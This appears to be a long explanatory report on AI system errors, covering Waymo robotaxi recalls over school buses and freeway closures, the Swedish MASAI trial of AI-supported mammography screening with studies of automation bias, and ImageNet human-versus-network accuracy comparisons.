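Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm (a stop sign that swings out from its side), according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along the bus's left side, passing near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week by then, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

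NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of why its cars passed school buses that were stopped with their stop arms out. Waymo's engineers had designed the software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Combined with the earlier design, this change sometimes led a car waiting for a school bus to conclude that it was obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and to drive on to make way.

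Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company decided on a recall on 2 December, after the repair was complete. The recall required no garage visits because Waymo owns the cars and updates their software remotely.

### Violations after the repair

The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations by 20 November. In one, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to the district's letter, quoted by Michigan Public (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses. Four days later, NHTSA's head of defect investigations emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). A district spokesperson told CBS News that the company had refused.

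Waymo said the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those cars may not have received the update yet. Such a delay cannot explain the 20th citation in Austin, which Waymo had received by 1 December, if that violation happened after 17 November, as the district's account implies.

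The figures also suggest that the faulty priority rule did not cause all the violations. Waymo told NHTSA that it knew of 12 related citations, all for events between 25 September and 14 November. But Austin alone had documented 19 violations by 20 November, and Atlanta's schools knew of six. Unless Waymo's count was incomplete, some of these violations had another cause, and correcting the rule might not have prevented them.

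In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to check whether the repair had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished the repair (Engadget, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*; The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

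The period without citations is some evidence of progress, given the 20 citations in Austin during the autumn of 2025. But it includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and acts on it. The first event that Waymo linked to the fault, on 22 September 2025, produced no citation, and the company found it through its own monitoring.

Waymo's chief safety officer said in January 2026 that its cars safely navigated thousands of school bus encounters a week, as Education Week (2026) reports. If that means at least 2,000, the cars had some 30,000 encounters in 15 weeks of the autumn term, and the 26 known violations in Austin and Atlanta would amount to fewer than one per 1,000. But some encounters may have been with moving buses, which require no stop, and officials probably missed some violations. A better denominator is the number of stopped buses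 the cars met, which NHTSA requested in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

### A wrong answer from a remote worker

On 12 January 2026, a car in Austin broke the law despite using remote assistance, Waymo's service for getting advice from a remote worker. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

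At about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather, a westbound school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three westbound cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed the bus, this time in the lane to the right of the Waymo car. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles, five of them with human drivers, passed the bus without crashing.

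The worker made the decisive mistake, but Waymo's designers had let one wrong answer set the car moving. Suppose a car asks this question 1,000 times when it is 90% sure that the signals are active, and they are active in 900 of those cases. If workers answer correctly 98% of the time, they would wrongly answer "no" in 18 of the 900 cases and correctly answer "no" in 98 of the other 100. About one "no" in six would therefore be wrong, even though the workers rarely make mistakes.

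These figures are invented, but a wrong "no" is clearly worse than a wrong "yes", because it can put a child in danger rather than just delay the car until the bus moves off. Designers could require a second opinion before a car passes a possible school bus, or keep the car waiting while its own cameras detect a stop arm. NHTSA had asked Waymo in December to explain the role of remote assistance and the criteria for passing a stopped bus.

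### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's robotaxis began using freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed how its cars detected and responded to closures.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. A passenger in a car that entered a construction zone that month said it sped up while construction signs, lights and police were visible in the distance, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway and pulled into a residential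 neighbourhood.

Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June. It wrote in its NHTSA filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), that the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second possible cause resembles the school bus fault, because in both cases the software ranked a reasonable aim above a more important one.

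The update made cars better at recognizing construction zones and gave the zones higher priority. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one, which limits the harm if the car recognizes the zone late. Slowing from 65 to 35 miles an hour, for example, removes 71% of a car's kinetic energy. Waymo also did more to identify planned closures in advance and expanded the help that remote workers could give. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, as Holt (2026) reported in late July in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

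### California's freeway ban

The repair did not last. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recorded eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake the California Highway Patrol during a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them to clear the road ahead. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past. A widely shared video showed an officer swerving in front of it to force it to slow down (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

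Waymo narrowed the conditions for freeway driving that day, but three more of its cars entered a coned-off construction area on 9 November. Waymo tightened the limits again over the next two days, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, banned Waymo's from all California freeways. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the latest incidents happened after Waymo's corrective measures.

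Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides nationwide the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). California's ban will remain until the company shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall of all 4,488 cars in its fleet. By the end of the month, it still had no repair that would let them return to freeways.

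### An officer hidden by traffic

Waymo filed another recall the same day, for cars that stopped obeying a police officer once they could no longer see him. The recall followed a crash that TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* dates to 8 May 2026. An officer directing traffic by hand signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it halted at the line, but passing vehicles then hid the officer. When the way ahead looked clear, the car drove on without permission and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction.

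The software had recognised the signal but stopped following it when the officer disappeared from view. A person knows that the order still stands when a lorry briefly blocks the view. According to Tiền Phong, Waymo linked no other collision to this fault. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, six months after the crash.

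### Floodwater and a power cut

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to floodwater too deep to cross on a road with a 40-mph limit. The car detected the water as a possible danger, slowed down and drove in. Slowing is sensible for a large puddle, but the only safe choice here was to stop. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

Waymo did not yet have a software fix, so on the day of the event it used weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from higher-speed roads that might flood. But CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. The first limits may have been too narrow, since they covered only higher-speed roads.

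In San Francisco, robotaxis had the opposite problem when they shut down during a power cut. A stopped car is unlikely to injure anyone by itself, but it can block other drivers, buses and fire engines. A power cut can turn off many traffic lights at once, so much of a fleet may need help at the same time.

Remote assistance works better for isolated problems than for such a citywide surge. As an illustration, suppose that 1,000 cars each need one minute of help per hour. About 17 workers would be busy on average, so a staff of 50 would be about three times the average need. But if all 1,000 cars asked for help at once, the last would wait almost 20 minutes.

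### Which errors were confident, and which situations were new?

The freeway incursions are the clearest examples of confident errors, since cars entered closed zones and kept driving at speed. The school bus cases were also confident errors, because cars drove on without requesting help, but they are less clear examples because the cars slowed or stopped first.

| Event | What happened | Type of failure | How familiar was the situation? |
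|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Cars slowed or stopped, then drove on | Confident error after initial caution | Common on the road and for Waymo |
| School bus in Austin, 12 January 2026 | The car stopped and asked, and a worker answered wrongly | Human error in remote help | Common on the road and for Waymo |
| Closed freeway lanes, April to November 2026 | Cars drove into the closures | Confident error | Common on the road, probably rare in Waymo's data |
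| Traffic break, 6 November 2026 | The car tried to pass the police | Confident error | Uncommon for most drivers |
| Officer directing traffic, 8 May 2026 | The car stopped, then drove on when it lost sight of the officer | Confident error after initial caution | Officers are familiar, but a hidden one is probably rare in the data |
| Floodwater, 20 April 2026 | The car slowed but did not stop | Too weak a response | Uncommon in most places |
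| San Francisco power cut | Cars shut down | Safe stop that can block traffic | Rare for everyone |

The fault arose from a change to Waymo's software. The company was already familiar with school buses, and they looked and behaved as they always had. The error appeared when a new prediction method interacted with an older rule about making way, so testing the new method alone could have missed it.

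Freeway closures are a better example of distribution shift. Most experienced drivers have seen many of them, but Waymo's driverless freeway service was only five months old at the time of the first recorded incursions. Closures also vary from night to night, and crews mark them with different arrangements of cones, signs and vehicles. Waymo has not published how many closures its software learned from, so a shortage of examples is only a plausible explanation.

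A large fleet also meets rare events regularly. Something that happens once per million miles would occur about twice a week in a fleet that drives two million miles a week, while a person who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet it once a century on average. Most people who met it would therefore rely on general knowledge of what police, cones or deep water mean. A robotaxi needs equally general knowledge, because its developers cannot prepare it for every version of such an event.

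### One fault in every car

Human drivers differ in the mistakes they make, but the cars in a robotaxi fleet run much the same software, so many can make the same mistake. Suppose one human driver in 100 would misread a particular lane closure and drive in. If a fleet's software misread it, many of the robotaxis that arrived could drive in, although differences in traffic and viewing angle might keep some out.

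The incursions came in groups, with five cars on 19 April, seven on 18 May, and three each on 5 and 9 November. An average error rate doesn't show this clustering. If a construction crew could stop work after the first car, seven cars in one night would put the crew in more danger than one car on each of seven nights, even though the yearly total would be the same.

Each recall therefore covered every car with the affected system. The number of cars is growing, so the same kind of mistake can now occur in more places at once. A May 2025 recall covered 1,212 cars (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025), about a quarter as many as the two recalls of November 2026.

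Shared software also lets a company correct every car quickly. Waymo updated its whole fleet for the school bus fault in 12 days and applied the first flood limits within a day. No one could retrain every human driver that quickly. But updates can spread new faults just as fast. The August 2025 release reached most cars in mid-September, and the first known school bus event followed on September 22. A company therefore has to test each update for mistakes in situations its cars already handle well, and a gradual release helps only if the company notices new mistakes before the update reaches every car.

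### How far does the crash record answer the regulators?

Waymo has answered criticism by pointing to its crash record, especially its low rate of serious injuries. It also reported no collisions from the school bus fault or the 11 closed-lane incidents that autumn. In June 2026, according to Scripps News, CNN found hundreds of reports of risky manoeuvres, such as running red lights and driving into oncoming traffic. Waymo called the problems largely isolated and said that the overwhelming majority of rides were uneventful.

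Crash rates exclude violations that cause no collision. If each illegal pass of a school bus had a one-in-1,000 chance of hitting a child, there would be about a 97% chance that 26 passes caused no collision. By the rule of three, 26 passes without a collision rule out only a risk above roughly one in nine per pass. The absence of injuries is therefore very weak evidence that the behaviour was safe.

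Waymo's comparison with human drivers also covers only surface streets, not freeways. The DMV was concerned about construction workers on foot beside fast traffic, where a single collision could kill several people, and it had evidence that earlier repairs had failed. In its query, NHTSA is likewise asking whether a specific recall worked, which a low overall crash rate can't show.

Waymo's defence is stronger against demands to take its cars off the road altogether. If Waymo had suspended service in Austin during school travel times, some of its passengers would presumably have travelled in human-driven cars, which have a higher risk of an injury crash. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, as five did on 12 January. Waymo's claim that its cars do better than human drivers may be true, but testing it would require the number of violations per stopped bus for both, ideally from the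 same bus cameras.

People also disagree about whether to treat the fleet as one driver or as thousands. A person cited 20 times in one autumn for passing school buses would probably lose their licence, while the same 20 citations spread over many drivers would attract little attention. Counting per mile or per encounter gives a fairer estimate of the danger to the public. But a regulator deciding whether to require a repair has good reason to treat the fleet as one driver, because its other cars are likely to repeat the mistake. California's order addresses the recurring fault by barring the driverless cars from freeways, but lets them continue on surface streets.

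## Breast cancer screening: error rates in a randomised trial

Crash rates for robotaxis and human drivers are hard to compare because they drive different miles. Breast cancer screening allows a fairer test, because researchers can randomly choose which women's X-rays radiologists read with AI software. In a randomised Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists with the software found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, raised almost exactly as many false alarms and did 44% less reading. But the trial did not test the software alone, and in other experiments wrong advice from software misled even very experienced radiologists.

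### Reading a mammogram

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Swedish clinics invite women for one every 18 to 24 months, whether or not they have symptoms, and normally take two views of each breast. Two radiologists read each examination, as European guidelines recommend, and can discuss difficult cases at a consensus meeting. They then clear the woman or recall her for further tests.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, assume that a radiologist reads about 50 examinations an hour, or one every 72 seconds. Saving time matters more to the clinic than to the woman being screened, because breast radiologists are scarce and spend most of their reading time on healthy women. In the Swedish trial, pairs of radiologists found cancer in five women per 1,000.

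Three measures describe how well screening works:

- Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whose cancer screening finds.
- Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening clears.
- An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening, or within two years of a woman's last one.

Researchers count interval cancers as an imperfect measure of missed cancers because they can't biopsy every woman whom the radiologists cleared. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 31% of cases and nothing abnormal in the other 69%. Better reading by radiologists could therefore prevent only a minority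 of interval cancers.

### How the trial worked

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) enrolled women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the procedure:

1. After a radiographer had taken the images, a computer randomly assigned each of 105,934 women to screening with software or to standard double reading. The women did not know their group, but the radiologists did.
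2. In the software group, a commercial neural network called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer.
3. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those that scored 10.
4. The radiologists could see the score from the start. At scores of 8 or more the software also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists had instructions to read the images first and turn on the marks at the end.
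5. The trial team told the radiologists to recall women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists made every final decision.
6. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without software.

The same 16 radiologists worked in both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to work in, so the results are unlikely to be due to one group having better readers.

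Transpara's developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. They included earlier mammograms with visible cancers that radiologists had missed, so the software could learn from radiologists' mistakes as well as their successes.

Lång and colleagues report how many cancers the radiologists found at each level of risk among roughly the first 40,000 women in the software group.

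| Score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

About 7% of the examinations contained 85% of the cancers found, so a second radiologist could concentrate on a small group. The table slightly overstates the software's performance, because radiologists searched hardest where the score was high. The software failed to score another 306 examinations. Two radiologists read these in the usual way, so the failures were safe and the clinic lost only some time.

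### More cancers found with less reading

The table converts the final results of the trial into counts for 10,000 women.

| Per 10,000 women screened | With software | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 64 | 50 |
| Interval cancers | 15 | 18 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 146 | 145 |
| Readings by radiologists | 11,547 | 20,747 |

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, with a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. Since the false alarm rate hardly differed, the radiologists with AI support were better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, not just more willing to recall women.

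The 44% reduction in MASAI is in the number of readings, including those at consensus meetings. At 50 examinations an hour, it would save about 184 hours per 10,000 women, but the trial team did not measure the time. Software could also make each reading faster or slower. In an experiment reported in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), software cut the average reading time from 21 seconds to 13. The paper cites an earlier study in which the average rose from 63 seconds to 72.

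### Is the 12% fall in interval cancers real?

Doctors diagnosed 82 interval cancers in the software group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the control group (1.76 per 1,000). Gommers and colleagues aimed to show that the software did not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, a goal known as non-inferiority. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit is below 1.20, so the trial met its goal.

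The interval also includes 1, which would mean no difference. Per 10,000 women, the result is compatible with anything from about six fewer interval cancers to three more. If the software made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The Lancet's press release, which appears in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), nevertheless presents the 12% fall as an effect of the software. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, more accurately calls it non-significant.

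The software group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), large (38 against 48) or of an aggressive type (43 against 59). This pattern is encouraging, but each difference is small enough to be due to chance. One cancer can also be in all three categories, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence.

The trial team used its judgement to set the 20% margin, weighing the risk of more interval cancers against the reduction in reading. It would have accepted the software even if up to 3.5 more women per 10,000 might have had an interval cancer. A health service with plenty of radiologists might reasonably have set a stricter limit.

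The evidence for the gain in sensitivity is statistically stronger, but the gain is hard to interpret. The share of cancers missed fell by a quarter, from 26.2% to 19.5%, while the rate of interval cancers fell by only 12%. The two figures differ because the software group had more known cancers, 420 against 355. Random groups of this size should have similar numbers of cancers, and chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. Most likely, radiologists using the software found some cancers that would otherwise have stayed hidden for more than two years.

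Finding a dangerous cancer that early could save a life. But some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and finding one of these, which doctors call overdiagnosis, leads to needless treatment. Hernström and colleagues argue that most of the 76 extra cancers mattered, because 53 were invasive and none of the others belonged to the lowest grade of the most common non-invasive type. However, 33 of the 53 invasive cancers were grade I, which usually grows most slowly, so some overdiagnosis remains possible. Later screening rounds should help settle this, because catching dangerous cancers earlier should leave fewer advanced ones to find.

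### How well does software read alone?

MASAI compared two ways of organising radiologists, and in both, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Gommers says in the press release that the study does not support replacing radiologists. The results by score show how much the radiologists contributed.

| Recall rule, first 40,000 women in the software group | Known cancers among those recalled | Women recalled without a known cancer |
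|---|---|---|
| Radiologists decide, with software (the trial) | 244 | 617 |
| Recall every score of 10 automatically | 208 | 2,667 |
| Recall only the top 1% automatically | 136 | 354 |

The last two rows are calculations, because nobody used those rules. They may somewhat understate the software's accuracy, since some of the women it flagged and the radiologists cleared may have had cancer. A threshold between the two would also balance false alarms and missed cancers better. But the automatic rule at a score of 10 would have produced more than four times as many false alarms as the radiologists, while finding fewer known cancers.

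Other studies are more favourable to software alone. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues took 758 old mammograms from a Stockholm hospital, half of them from women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years. A different product, Lunit's Insight MMG, flagged 261 of the 379 cancers and 15 of the 379 healthy women. In the original screening, at least one of two radiologists had flagged 241 cancers and 17 healthy women, so the software was slightly better on both counts. But the radiologists then held a consensus meeting, which reduced their false alarms to six and their detected cancers by nine. The software had no equivalent second step.

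Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute and colleagues tested software during real screening of 55,581 women. They found that software alone performed on par with two radiologists, according to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site. But the software replaced only the first readings. Hernström and colleagues explain that examinations above its threshold went to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists could see the software's findings. Under such a system, radiologists would not need to look at most mammograms, but people would still decide whom to recall.

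Software alone may also be approaching a limit, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study. A newer version of Transpara gave a random mammogram with cancer a higher risk score than a random one without cancer 92.8% of the time. Three other systems had reached between 92.1% and 92.8% on Norwegian data. The researchers suggest that the remaining challenge is how best to combine software with radiologists.

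### Other scanners, updates and populations

Transpara's makers calibrated its risk scores so that about a tenth of examinations would receive each score, but in MASAI only 7.2% scored 10. Although this mild distribution shift did no obvious harm, it shows that a clinic can't assume the maker's thresholds will divide its patients as intended.

A new scanner or an image-processing upgrade could cause a larger shift, because either one changes the contrast and texture of every image. Suppose an upgrade raised the share of examinations scoring 10 from 7% to 14%. A clinic that screened 10,000 women would have about 700 extra readings and probably more recalls, so its staff would soon notice. If the upgrade instead lowered the scores, some women with cancer would lose their second reader, and staff would at first notice only a lighter workload.

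MASAI could not measure such effects, because all its images came from the same model of mammography machine. Lång and colleagues expect the software's performance to vary with image processing, but probably less than performance varies between radiologists. That is plausible, but a bad upgrade affects every case at once, like a software fault in a robotaxi fleet.

Software updates can also change the scores. In the Norwegian study, the version of Transpara used in MASAI scored 87.1% of the cancers found at screening as 10, and the newer version scored 93.5% of them as 10. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening, the share stayed at about 45%.

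Evidence from other populations is limited. In a Spanish study that Hernström and colleagues describe, software raised detection from 5.7 to 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women and the recall rate from 6.2% to 6.6%. The gain in detection is therefore not confined to Sweden, but even without the software, the Spanish recall rate was three times as high as in MASAI's control group. Two radiologists also still read every mammogram, so the study provides little evidence on whether one would be enough. Neither MASAI nor the clinics recorded ethnicity, so it is unknown whether the software works equally well across ethnic groups.

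Tumours are hard for both people and software to detect in dense breast tissue, because the tissue and the tumours both look white on an X-ray. For women with extremely dense breasts, sensitivity in MASAI was 71.1% with software and 60% without it, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Even with software, sensitivity was still well below the average of 80.5%.

The mix of mammograms radiologists are given also affects how they read them. In the Stockholm experiment, radiologists reading the 758 mammograms without software found 81% of the cancers, compared with 61% in the original screening, but their specificity fell from 98% to 67%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers gradually noticed how common cancer was in the set and became more willing to flag mammograms as suspicious. Sorting by risk could have a similar effect in a clinic, because it gives radiologists one list where cancer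 is common and another where it is very rare.

### When the software is wrong

People tend to accept wrong suggestions from automated systems, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this on 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings, after seeing a rating that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

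| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Experience made almost no difference when the AI's advice was right and a large difference when it was wrong, although five people are a small sample. The drop in accuracy is not a direct measure of missed cancers, because a wrong rating can be a small disagreement that leaves the woman's care unchanged, and because the researchers chose the AI's errors themselves.

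AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a later experiment in which Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues had ten people read 60 cases, first unaided and then, six weeks later, with a real software product. The readers readily took the absence of a mark as reassurance, and in the 14 cases where the software had missed a cancer, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. They were good at dismissing false marks, and in the 14 cases where the software had marked something harmless, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

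Al-Bazzaz and colleagues saw the same tendency. After seeing the software's output, their readers withdrew an alarm 168 times and raised a new one six times. They were right to withdraw 111 of those alarms, but the other 57 were for women who had cancer. After the consensus meetings, the readers using software had missed 39 cancers that they found without it, and had found 16 that they missed without it. False alarms fell from 124 to 53. The software shifted the readers towards its own balance of lower sensitivity and higher specificity.

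These experiments included a far higher proportion of difficult or wrongly scored cases than a clinic would see, so their results are compatible with the rise in sensitivity in MASAI. For example, suppose software flags 90 of every 100 visible cancers, and readers' sensitivity on the 10 it misses falls by 32 percentage points, as in the Nottingham experiment. Readers would then miss about three more cancers, but the software would offset that loss if it raised their sensitivity on the other 90 by about four points. MASAI measured the net effect of good and bad advice in real screening, and the benefit was clearly larger than the harm.

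That average does not protect a woman whose cancer gets a low score. Because of this confident error, one radiologist reads her scan instead of two, and the low score may also make that radiologist less suspicious.

### Calibration, monitoring and delayed display

Clinics can correct for shifted scores by recalibrating the software locally. The MASAI team did some of this when it used its own patients' scores to set the cut-off for the top 1% at 9.8. A clinic could do the same after each change of scanner or software. Recalibration restores the intended number of examinations classed as high-risk, but it can't help if the new images have made the software worse at ranking examinations by risk.

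Hiding the software's output until the radiologist has formed an opinion might reduce automation bias. MASAI initially hid the marks but showed the risk score from the start. Lång and colleagues chose to show the score early, hoping that a low score would make radiologists less likely to raise false alarms and a high one would make them search harder. Hiding the score might therefore remove some of the benefit along with the bias. Dratsch suggests other safeguards, such as showing how confident the software is and making radiologists feel accountable for their decisions. Chen and colleagues want software makers to set thresholds that minimise missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. But more marks take longer to review. Readers spent 34 seconds on cases with at least four marks and 25 seconds on cases with none.

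The bias could also grow as radiologists get used to the software. The increase in detection was 20% after about 80,000 women and 29% by the end of the trial. Hernström and colleagues think the rise may reflect practice and growing trust. Lång and colleagues warn that this trust could become over-reliance, so they want clinics to monitor performance continually.

A clinic would notice a rise in recalls much sooner than a rise in interval cancers. If it screens 10,000 women and normally recalls 210 of them, a rise to 300 would quickly be obvious. It would expect about 18 interval cancers among the same women and would have to wait two years to count them. Even then, a 20% increase would add only three or four, which is less than the ordinary variation from chance. MASAI needed about 100,000 women to rule out a rise of that size, so health services would have to pool their records to detect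 one.

The MASAI team is storing the trial's mammograms and will run new versions of the software on them to avoid waiting two years after every update. The team already knows which women had cancer, so it can check the new scores immediately. This test can reveal a version that ranks cancers badly, but it can't show how radiologists would respond to that version's advice or how it would score images from another scanner.

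## Image recognition: human-level scores and confident errors

The neural networks that score mammograms are the same kind of program that became famous for labelling ordinary photographs. In 2015, one of these networks beat the human error rate on ImageNet, the best-known test of image recognition, but that human rate came from one man. In later tests, people did better on newly collected photographs, while the best networks have matched or beaten them on artificially distorted ones. Networks can also assign labels with almost total confidence to images unlike any they were trained on, and the usual remedies only partly prevent this.

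### One man's error rate

ImageNet contains more than 14 million photographs sorted by hand into over 20,000 categories, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). An annual contest that began in 2010 used 1,000 of the categories and about 1.2 million training images. Programs could give five guesses for each test image, and they made an error if none matched the official label. The winner's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when a deep neural network won, and to 6.7% in 2014.

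*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes how the organisers then measured people on the same task. A person looked at an image beside a list of all 1,000 categories, each illustrated with 13 examples, and picked five categories. Untrained people did badly because they often didn't know that the right category existed, so the organisers relied on two people who had practised.

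In *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, Andrej Karpathy (2014), whose Stanford laboratory organised the contest, reports that he practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 others and got 5.1% wrong. GoogLeNet, the winning network of 2014, got 6.8% of the same images wrong. The other person practised on only 100 images, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. About half of those errors came from overlooking the right category. With less practice, the famous human error rate of 5.1% might therefore have been more than twice as high. Both people took about a minute per image on average.

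Karpathy and the network made different kinds of mistakes. The table gives the main causes.

| Cause of the error | Karpathy | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing similar breeds or species | 28 | 7 |
| Not knowing that the category was an option | 18 | Does not apply |
| Several objects in the picture | 12 | 24 |
| Very small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Photo filter that changed colours or contrast | 0 | 13 |
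| Drawing, toy, statue or other abstract form | 0 | 6 |

Most of Karpathy's errors came from gaps in his knowledge of dog breeds and of the list of categories. The network more often missed things any adult would recognise, such as sunglasses on a person's face.

### Beating 5.1%

In February 2015, Microsoft researchers reported an error rate of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*. To their knowledge, it was the first published result to surpass humans on the task. The margin was only 0.16 percentage points, far less than the uncertainty in Karpathy's score, which was based on 1,500 images and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 6%.

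Later networks left less room for doubt. ResNet won the 2015 contest with an error rate of 3.57%, and the 2017 winner reached 2.25%. (*Introduction to Computer Vision* credits ResNet with being the first to beat the human figure, but the Microsoft result of February came earlier.)

The Microsoft researchers warned that their result did not show that machines are better than people at object recognition in general. The scoring also helped programs that could not tell similar categories apart. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, for example, so a program that recognises a turtle can list all five and be sure to include the right one.

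### New photographs from the same source

A network that has learned to recognise objects should do equally well on new photographs of the same kind. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building a second test set of 10,000 images, as similar to the original as possible. They took photographs from Flickr, the source of the originals, and used only those uploaded in a similar period. They also gave workers on the same crowdsourcing platform the original instructions for checking the labels.

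Every network did worse on the new photographs. When only the top guess counted, accuracy typically fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best network's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With five guesses allowed, its accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the networks scored lower because the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of the candidate images they had collected, the scores returned almost to their original level. Another possible explanation is that researchers had spent years adjusting their networks to the old test images, but the results don't fit it well. The newest networks should then have lost the most, because their designers had the most earlier attempts to learn from. They lost slightly less than older ones, and the ranking hardly changed.

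### Five people against 72 networks

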